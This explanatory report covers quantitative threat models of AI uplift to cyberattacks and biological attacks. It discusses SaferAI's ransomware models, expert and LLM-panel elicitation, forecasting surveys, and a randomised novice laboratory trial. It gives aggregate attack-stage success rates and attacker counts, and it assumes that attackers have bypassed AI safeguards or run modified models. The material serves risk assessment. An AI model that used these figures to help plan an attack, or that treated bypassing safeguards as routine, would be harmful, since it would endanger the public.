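In the last column, the attacker's intent is a fixed assumption. For the electricity companies, the number of blackouts a year depends mainly on how often a crisis makes a government want one, which cybersecurity experts have no special ability to predict. Harm in the espionage scenario is hard to estimate because the researchers measure all harm in dollars for simplicity, and a stolen missile design has no obvious price.

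### Stages and baselines

Each model divides an attack into stages, and the researchers include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. If an attacker can try two independent methods at a stage and needs only one to work, the chance of passing the stage is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), where P(A) and P(B) are the two methods' chances of success. If those chances are 30% and 40%, the attacker has a 58% chance of passing the stage.

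For ransomware against smaller firms, the baseline assumes about 200 gangs. It gives them a 60% chance of initial access, 50% of execution, 70% of privilege escalation, 65% of lateral movement and 80% of impact, when they lock the victim's files. Multiplied together, these give an overall chance of success of about 11%. Around 30% of victims then pay.

The researchers took such figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the trade press. One expert reviewed each model, and the researchers usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. Some of the underlying numbers change quickly. According to the figures the researchers cite, the ransomware service LockBit brought in an average of about $53,000 per American attack between 2020 and May 2023. Its affiliates, the gangs that rent the software, collected about $30,000 on average in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, after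 police had disrupted the service. A mistaken baseline for ransoms largely cancels out when the result is a multiple ("three times the risk without AI"), but it distorts any total in dollars.

### Exercises as a measure of AI

To describe each hypothetical AI model to the experts, Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. They wanted tests with fixed scoring, tasks they could rank by difficulty, and room for models to improve. BountyBench is a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The human experts saw five tasks from each benchmark.

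Placing a real model on this scale requires rough approximation. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from an OpenAI system that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks total 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 total 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

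They then looked for the hardest task within that limit that the human experts had seen. They chose one they say ranks 13th, but it is 16th in their table. If the table is right, by their rule they should have chosen the task ranked third.

On Cybench, by contrast, the approximation understates the model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half of the exercises that had taken the fastest human team between 21 and 90 minutes. In the human experts' model, it counts as able to solve only an 11-minute exercise, because the next hardest exercise the experts had seen was just above its estimated level. The point representing "current AI" in the human estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

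### From ranges to a distribution of harm

For each factor and each task, the experts answer twice in the IDEA format, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between.

A computer fits a curve to each answer. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars it uses a PERT distribution, a form of beta distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

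mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

If an expert's best guess is 250 gangs and the fitted curve runs from 150 to 1,000, the mean is about 358. This is well above the best guess because the range extends much further above it than below. The curve also assigns zero probability to more than 1,000 gangs. Such a limit suits a count of gangs better than damage, where a few enormous losses can make up much of the total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they should model such extremes separately.

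A Bayesian network connects the factors. This is a diagram in which each quantity's probability distribution depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. In this network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, and the factors combine to give annual harm.

Each simulation run uses the answers of one randomly chosen expert, so the final distribution is a mixture of the experts' separate views. If eight of nine experts think AI triples the risk and the ninth thinks it multiplies it by 100, the average multiple is almost 14, although most runs give about three. Something like this seems to have happened in the human study, where the mean increase in risk was above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

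### Nine experts on ransomware

The human study covered only ransomware against smaller firms. Nine experts each made about 50 estimates a round. The ten factors were the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the chance of success at each of five stages of the attack, the chance of payment, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery.

Murray and colleagues had no correct answers to score the experts against, so they measured what they call coherence to consensus. This is the rank correlation, for each expert, between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group mean. A score near 1 means that the expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group mean. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38.

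A low score could mean that an expert was overconfident, or that the expert was rightly sure of something no one else in the group knew. A high score is also ambiguous. If the calculation pools dollars with probabilities, the dollar answers will have wider ranges and larger distances simply because of their units.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the probability of success. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed much the same.

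The researchers point out that some of this is arithmetic. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so even an AI that never failed could at most double the chance of success at any one of the five stages, and making all five certain would multiply the overall success rate by about nine. The number of gangs has no such limit, so an expert who expects 2,000 gangs instead of 200 multiplies the estimated total risk by ten with that answer alone.

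The experts' reasons suggest that the rest of the disagreement was about how criminals behave. Some said that the hardest part of getting into ransomware was being accepted as an affiliate, for which LockBit had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI does not remove that barrier. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old published code, especially where law enforcement is weak, but some experts doubted that victims would take an unknown gang's threats seriously.

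The experts had a similar argument about the number of attempts. AI could take over the slowest technical work, so a gang could attack many more firms each year, but it might not want to if more attacks meant more attention from the police. According to the summary of the discussion, the experts found this hard to take into account.

Much of the model's information about intent is in these two counts. Experts in network intrusion can judge whether an AI model would help at a given stage, but they have less basis for judging how many people want to join a gang or how much risk of arrest a gang will accept. An analyst who used only the estimates on which the experts agreed would have a model of capability with little information about intent. A later panel could include police investigators and ransom negotiators, and could split the estimate of the number of gangs into how many could carry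 out the attack with AI and what share of those would want to.

The average gang's improvement can also be a poor guide to how many successful attacks AI adds. One argument in the discussion was that eight sellers account for 80% of listings of stolen network access, and that ransomware attacks are probably just as concentrated among a few gangs. AI might greatly help the weaker gangs but add few successful attacks if those gangs rarely attack.

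The experts' probability estimates for getting extortion victims to pay were among the most varied. Some experts thought a capable model would help gangs find more damaging data or write more persuasive demands, particularly in a foreign language. Others thought payment depended on company policy and professional negotiators. Many found it hard to infer anything about extortion from hacking exercises.

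### Results and the warning attached to them

In the human study, the estimated total risk and chance of extreme losses both rose with every harder task. Language models acting as experts, rather than a human panel, supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios, including espionage, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. Expected harm rose further once the AI could solve every task on the scale. The attacker's skill level did not predict the size of the increase.

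Murray and colleagues also calculated each factor's share of the increase in harm, comparing logarithms because the factors multiply. In the invented extortion example from the first section, where harm rose 5.4-fold, the doubling of attempts per attacker accounts for 41% of the increase, the number of actors and the success rate for 24% each, and harm per success for 11%. In SaferAI's models, the largest contributor varied, but it was never attempts per attacker.

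Expected harm fell in the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible, but the researchers found another cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline is the PERT curve above, with a best guess of 250 gangs and a mean of 358. If the estimate with AI has the same best guess but runs from 200 to 300, its mean is 250. The number of gangs in the model then falls by 30%, although the best guess hasn't changed.

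The researchers "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making" at this stage. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. This requires errors to be similar across scenarios, but the apparent fall in espionage suggests they are not.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

The nine experts were a convenience sample, and the two benchmarks, BountyBench and Cybench, covered only part of what they had to judge. Neither benchmark includes social engineering, for example. The experts' estimates of uplift rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks, perhaps because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks or because its five tasks span a wider range of difficulty.

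All the estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they run a modified model. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets such access. An analyst should apply that factor only to the uplift, not to the whole risk. If full access would raise annual harm from $10 million to $50 million and 30% of attackers obtain it, the expected harm is $22 million, assuming the attackers are otherwise alike. Multiplying the whole $50 million by 30% would give $15 million and wrongly imply that AI safeguards also prevent attacks that don't need AI.

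The models also assume that defences stay the same, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Phishing shows how much this assumption can matter. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated, AI-written messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages without a false alarm. A filter that did as well in practice would cut the clicks per 100 AI-written messages from 54 to between one and two. But attackers would test their messages against the filter, and many firms would never install it.

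New kinds of attack are harder to estimate. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a nuclear facility, the baseline number of attempts is zero, so an estimate expressed as a multiple of the baseline is useless. The expert has to give an absolute number instead, and it will mostly reflect a guess about intent.

### After October 2025

Cybench scores were rising quickly when SaferAI ran its models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of the exercises. By autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 that Anthropic tested it on. The BountyBench figure was probably already out of date, because BountyBench's public ranking had no results for newer models.

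The "current AI" results are now more than a year old, and developers have replaced the models they describe with stronger ones. The results for an AI that solves every task on the scale are now more relevant, but the experts were least certain about that level, and none of them had seen such a model in use.

The scale also has an upper limit. Its hardest Cybench task ranks 38th of 42, and two models that can both solve it get the same risk estimate, however much they differ in other ways. This is why the researchers wanted benchmarks on which models could still improve. When models can no longer do so, SaferAI will have to choose harder tests and ask experts for new estimates.

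### Costs and thresholds

Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues of how much AI reduces the cost of cyber attacks. The study drew on more than 12,000 incidents of AI use in such attacks. Experts identified the bottlenecks in typical attacks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of the total resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced the cost of each. For example, if AI halves the cost of a step that takes 40% of the budget, the whole attack becomes 20% cheaper.

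Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the chance of success because it applies to more kinds of risk. However, cost has an advantage for judging intent, because attackers consider it when deciding whether to attack. In adversarial risk analysis, the less a group would lose if an attack failed, the lower the chance of success it needs before the attack seems worthwhile.

Some AI companies have used an attacker's cost or time to define risk thresholds in their safety policies. Magic set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubled an operator's productivity, but later dropped it. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that most companies rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" uplift and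 treat the threshold as yes-or-no. Many also compare a new model with earlier AI instead of with a world without AI. If each of ten successive models raised the risk by 10%, none would look alarming compared with the one before, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

The Berkeley researchers propose a Bayesian network that would estimate the probability of crossing a threshold and update as evidence arrived. For phishing, its variables would include the credibility of the messages, the type of attacker, the detection rate and the speed at which defenders adapt. The network would also infer causes from effects, such as the likely causes of a rise in successful attacks. SaferAI's simplified network calculates the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but it cannot use the outcome of one stage to revise the probability of another.

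An analyst would give each expert estimate a weight, as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 20%, with a weight of 20 cases, equivalent to four successes in 20 attempts. If records then show 35 successes in 100 real attempts, the updated estimate is 39 out of 120, or 32.5%. With a weight of 200 cases, the updated estimate would be 25%. Jackson and colleagues suggest setting the weight by the expert's own confidence. This would give the most confident experts the most influence, although the Great Barrier Reef study found that self-rated expertise had no important correlation with accuracy.

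A network of this kind would also require many more estimates. If an outcome depends on four variables with three levels each, somebody has to supply a distribution for each of the 81 combinations, unless the analyst assumes a simpler relationship. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small and address only a few thresholds. They acknowledge that their sample threshold, which refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", still has some of the faults they criticise.

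They propose several tests of such a network, including whether it covers all the important variables and whether it agrees with other measures of risk. The most demanding test is whether it would have predicted real incidents, such as the two AI-assisted campaigns that Anthropic reported in August and November 2025, from information available beforehand. A network that predicted attacks everywhere would also pass, so the test must include periods and targets without attacks. Undetected intrusions make such cases hard to identify, especially in espionage.

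## Expert estimates of AI-assisted biological attack

Estimates of AI-assisted biological attack depend almost entirely on experts' judgement, because no attacker is known to have caused an epidemic with an engineered virus. Ransomware models, by contrast, can start from recent crime statistics. Laboratory trials can check part of the experts' judgement by measuring how much an AI model helps untrained people do the laboratory work.

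### Forecasts for 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest survey of its kind when it appeared in July 2025. The respondents were 46 experts, from places such as top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity think tanks, and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had shown a particular ability by early 2026.

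| Scenario | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar.

The medians in the second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A high test score only suggests that AI might help people make a virus, whereas in the influenza scenario it already helps half of all non-experts do so. The influenza scenario should therefore be far more dangerous, yet its median is slightly lower (1.25% versus 1.5%). The gap could be chance, but a much higher median for the influenza scenario would have given more confidence in the estimates. Some experts may have responded more to the general idea of a dangerous AI model than to the details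 of each scenario.

The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is an unconditional forecast for 2028, not an estimate for a world without AI, so it should already include each expert's guess about how good AI will be by then. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance that AI reaches the test score, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it does and 0.3% overall. The risk if AI falls short must then be about 0.17%, because 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is 0.3%. For this expert, the risk is nine times as high if AI reaches the score as if it falls short, although it is only five times the 0.3% baseline.

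The figures also mix accidents with attacks. In a later survey on almost the same question, the Forecasting Research Institute specified that "human-caused" covers laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases. If accidents make up 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points and AI adds only to attacks, the risk of an attack rises from 0.1% to 1.3%, or thirteenfold. If accidents make up 0.1 points, it rises sevenfold. AI could also cause more accidents, since more inexperienced people would be handling viruses. Modellers therefore cannot work out from these medians how many people intend to start an epidemic.

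The institute's chart shows confidence intervals for the medians, not how much the experts disagree. The later survey gives a better idea of that. The median estimate among its 77 respondents was also 0.3%, for an outcome that included outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference, while the stated AI abilities multiplied the median expert's risk estimate by only five. The experts in the 2015 bioweapons Delphi also disagreed widely.

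### The estimated effect of safeguards

The safeguards in the table's last row are keeping frontier models proprietary, protecting them against jailbreaking and requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders. The experts estimated that together these would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk above 0.3%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the same safeguards also brought the estimated risk close to 0.3% in a milder scenario where AI enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

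Those numbers support the package as a whole but don't show how much each part contributes. If most of the benefit comes from screening, a government could achieve much of it without regulating AI. But one downloadable model with the same skills could undo the benefit if it comes mostly from keeping models proprietary.

Screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so the fairest comparison for the 0.4% is the risk with screening but without the AI ability. If that risk were 0.2%, for example, AI would still double it, even though 0.4% is close to 0.3%.

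### A test that AI passed early

The test in the survey was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Its designers developed it with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best of five teams of virologists by April 2025, although most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The model also beat 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities.

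Taken literally, the conditional forecast implies that the median expert should then have raised their estimate of the risk for 2028 to about 1.5%. The institute began its later survey after publishing the o3 result, yet the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents were different and included more superforecasters, but it gives some reason to doubt that people's conditional forecasts predict how they will react when the condition comes true.

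An expert who expects AI to reach a score in 2032 but is told to assume it does so by early 2026 will probably imagine faster progress in every other skill too. Part of the increase to 1.5% may come from those other skills, so the increase may overstate the effect of troubleshooting advice alone.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on tasks that model making a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

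A random half of the participants could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

| Result | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
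| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference on the main measure could easily have arisen by chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

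After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than the same result across 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who fails early is missing from all the later ones.

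The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to find money, buy equipment or hide from the police, and they practised the stages separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. But real attackers might keep going for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### What the forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives their median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

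| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The trial was too small to measure a modest benefit from AI, but its results were inconsistent with the forecast of 27%. If each person in the AI group had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 would be less than one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 280. The internet-only group's result was more consistent with its forecast. At a true rate of 12%, five or fewer successes would occur about 9% of the time.

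The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, perhaps because people who do a task every day forget how hard it was to learn. They misjudged novices' ability more than the effect of AI. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a multiple of 2. The virologists' forecasts may therefore be more useful to a threat modeller who needs to know how much AI multiplies success, but the superforecasters' are better for estimating the number of capable novices.

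None of the differences between the groups of forecasters was statistically significant at the 5% level. When the institute repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest more than three-quarters of the time. But all the forecasters were predicting the same trial, so one unexpected laboratory result could make a whole group look accurate or inaccurate.

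### A small change in estimated risk

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

That is a small response to a large surprise, but it may be reasonable if novices account for only part of the danger. The institute also asked how the outbreak risk would change if the trial were repeated with newer models and the AI group had more success.

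| Assumed success with AI | Median outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These three points lie almost on a straight line. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk, and at zero success the extended line gives a risk of about 0.2%. So the forecasters answered as if novices of this kind caused about a third of the risk at 5% success, and accidents, trained biologists, states and other sources caused the rest.

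The forecasters' answers were also much closer together in the second survey, which the institute describes as greater consensus. But by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some of the convergence could be the well-known drift towards the median in Delphi studies.

### How the two errors fit together

AI matched top virologists on a test at least five years earlier than experts expected. They then expected AI at that level to help novices far more than it did. Both errors make sense if good answers are only one of several things a novice needs.

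Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. The participants' ratings suggest that hands-on technique was also difficult to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and between the second and eighth weeks the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping.

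*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that could be solved at a computer, some of which took hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on some tests. The estimated benefit in the laboratory was smaller, a factor of 1.4 for a typical task.

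The trial may still understate what AI can do for a determined attacker. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, argued in an essay for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at the cell culture task.

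### What newer models changed

A new analysis of the trial's records suggests that hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrate on a task in which participants first had to plan by choosing suitable materials and a method.

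Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which gives a success rate of only 21%, but many of them had requested wrong materials too. The lower rate made poor technique seem to have stopped most of those who failed.

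The 41% probably overstates the average novice's technique, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models had often given bad advice about a problem that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. The better advice makes this a reasonable inference, but it is not a measure of how many more people would finish the work.

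AI companies' own assessments have also become more worrying. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the actor could not find elsewhere. In an earlier exercise for its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 64% on written plans with AI and 37% with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. These results come from trained people doing written work, so they neither confirm nor contradict the trial with novices.

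Older tests are becoming less useful for tracking this progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test tasks no longer show what newer models can do. Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks.

The forecasters may therefore have overcorrected. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of their answers for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, close to the figures they had just seen. They could be repeating the mistake experts made about the virology test, which was to assume that AI would improve slowly.

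A trial of each new model would settle such questions, but developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. METR's essay proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the essay gives as the cost of one well-known set of biology test questions.

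### From capable people to willing ones

Survey respondents estimate the overall risk directly. Righetti's 2025 model for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, calculates it starting from the number of people who could make a virus. The model covers only deliberate attacks by at most five people and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 deaths.

expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

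Operational success covers everything a laboratory trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The next table gives Righetti's central values. Where there are two values, the second assumes that AI coaches people both in the laboratory and in planning an attack. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
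| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Willing to try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attackers per thousand years | 6 → 12 | 2 → 44 | 0.7 → 13 |

Righetti estimates that each capable attacker has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. The central values therefore imply an annual risk of 0.17% without AI coaching and 1.4% with it. His simulations, which account for the uncertainty in each factor, give medians of 0.15% and about 1%.

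In the table, AI assistance reduces biology PhDs' share of capable attackers from about 70% to less than a fifth, and most of the risk then comes from graduates in other sciences and engineering. Biology PhDs make up most of the capable attackers without AI because they are far more likely to succeed and, in Righetti's estimate, more likely to try.

Righetti says the least is known about laboratory success, willingness and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. The scenario with AI assumes that people without a biology doctorate become twice as willing to try. If their willingness stayed the same, the central estimate would be 0.8% a year instead of 1.4%. Much of the model's result therefore comes from an assumption about intent, even though the model looks like an estimate of technical uplift. Like the US government's bioterrorism assessment, it treats intent as an input.

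If people who would fail are as willing as people who would succeed, the willingness figures without AI imply that two or three people a year spend at least a month trying to make a virus for an attack. An intelligence agency could check that number against the plots it knows about, allowing for those it has missed.

### What the surveys added to the model

To estimate laboratory success, Righetti used answers from the participants in the institute's July 2025 study. They estimated how long would-be attackers would keep trying and their chance of success after a given time. The median estimates were that about 35% would keep trying for three months, 15% for six months, 5% for a year and 1% for two years.

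The experts' median estimate of a science or engineering graduate's chance of making influenza virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining these estimates gives an overall success rate of about 1%, because most people give up before they have time to learn. Graduates who keep trying for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes. To make a large difference, AI would have to help people succeed within their first three to six months, before most of them stop.

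The medians again hide wide disagreement. Individual answers about laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude, and the specialists Righetti interviewed were just as divided. Some thought someone with a biology PhD would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources.

The next table compares Righetti's results with those of the 11 experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model.

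| | Annual chance of an epidemic, without AI coaching | With AI coaching | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| Median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 → 8,000 |

The brackets give 90% ranges. Righetti's range without AI extends well above his central estimate with AI, so he is more confident that AI raises the risk than he is about how large the risk is. If AI could also help people find new dangerous viruses, his estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

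The reviewers' similar figures provide only limited confirmation, because the reviewers were commenting on Righetti's analysis and could have anchored on his numbers. The institute's survey isn't an independent check either, since he used its answers to build his model, but the two sets of results can still be compared for consistency. Righetti expects nearly all the epidemics in his model to kill more than 100,000 people, so his 0.15% would make up about half of the survey's 0.3%. That leaves the other half for accidents, states and larger terrorist groups, which some biosecurity experts would find too little.

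The laboratory half of Righetti's AI scenario has a threshold of an additional 10% of graduates making influenza virus within three months. The Active Site trial is evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached it. Over eight weeks, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet-only group, on tasks that left out some of the difficulties of making the virus. A trial with newer models could give a better estimate than the assumed 11% laboratory success rate, but it would not improve the willingness figures, because its participants have no wish to harm anyone.

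## Language models as simulated experts

Righetti's model of biological attack needs only six numbers for each class of attacker, few enough for eleven reviewers to consider, while SaferAI's nine cyber models need thousands. For eight of them, SaferAI used an LLM panel, a set of large language model instances that an analyst prompts to act as experts in an elicitation.

### Cost and speed

In the human study of ransomware, each expert had to make 50 best guesses a round. At that rate, nine experts would have to make about 8,100 guesses to complete two rounds for all nine risk models. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

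*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the ransomware study with five instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in under 11 minutes, for about $11. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 took as long and cost $76. At these prices, an analyst can remove one piece of evidence or change an assumption about defences, then rerun the panel to see how much the answers change. This is harder to do with human experts because they would remember their first answers.

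### How a panel runs

The analyst first writes a persona for each panelist, with a job, a background and a way of reasoning. Lorenz and Fritz used personas of a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The analyst gives each persona to a separate instance of the model, along with an explanation of the Delphi process. All the instances get the same evidence pack, which describes the scenario, the baseline and the abilities of the attacker's AI.

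The rounds then follow the Delphi method. Each instance gives a best guess, a plausible range and written reasons. Another instance acts as the mediator and writes an anonymous summary, and the first instances may revise their answers after reading it. The analyst aggregates the final answers, usually with a mean or a median.

SaferAI's version is simpler. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five cybersecurity personas and told each to work out what skills a benchmark task requires, make a first estimate, check what its range would imply and then answer. SaferAI left out a second round, in which the personas would have seen each other's answers, because it had not significantly improved the estimates in early experiments.

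### SaferAI's comparison with people

Murray and colleagues compared the LLM panel with the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. The LLM panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%.

Small differences in probability estimates affect the result much less here than large differences in quantity estimates. If the LLM panel's probability for each of the attack's five stages were 6% lower than the human experts', the overall chance of success would be 27% lower. But if two of its quantity estimates were each 70% lower, the total would be 91% lower, or about one-eleventh as large. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the LLM panel's.

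Murray and colleagues suggest that the LLM panel may be underestimating the risk. But the human experts could equally be overestimating it, since a few very high answers seem to have raised their mean.

The personas also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. This agreement may be justified, or five copies of one model may be too similar to produce a realistic range of opinion.

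Some of the LLM panel's estimates fell as the attackers' AI became more capable. This is illogical, because under the prompt's assumptions an AI able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones. The estimates may have depended on how closely each task resembled the attack instead of how difficult it was. An AI that solves a hard cryptography puzzle might then seem less useful for moving through a company's network than one that solves an easy network puzzle. Or SaferAI may have ranked the tasks wrongly. Murray and colleagues also point out that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimate at each step.

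### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody knows the right answers to SaferAI's questions, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for related questions with known answers. They used the published success rates of AI agents (models with software that lets them run commands) on three cybersecurity benchmarks. One of these, CyberGym, tests whether agents can write code that triggers known software flaws. The researchers hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five personas to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks.

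| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results to predict | 30 (10 agents, three types of task) | 20 | 23 |
| Correlation with true results, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with true results, Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average error of the two models, percentage points | 5.7 and 6.1 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 5.6 and 4.9 |
| Error from using the average of the other results | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

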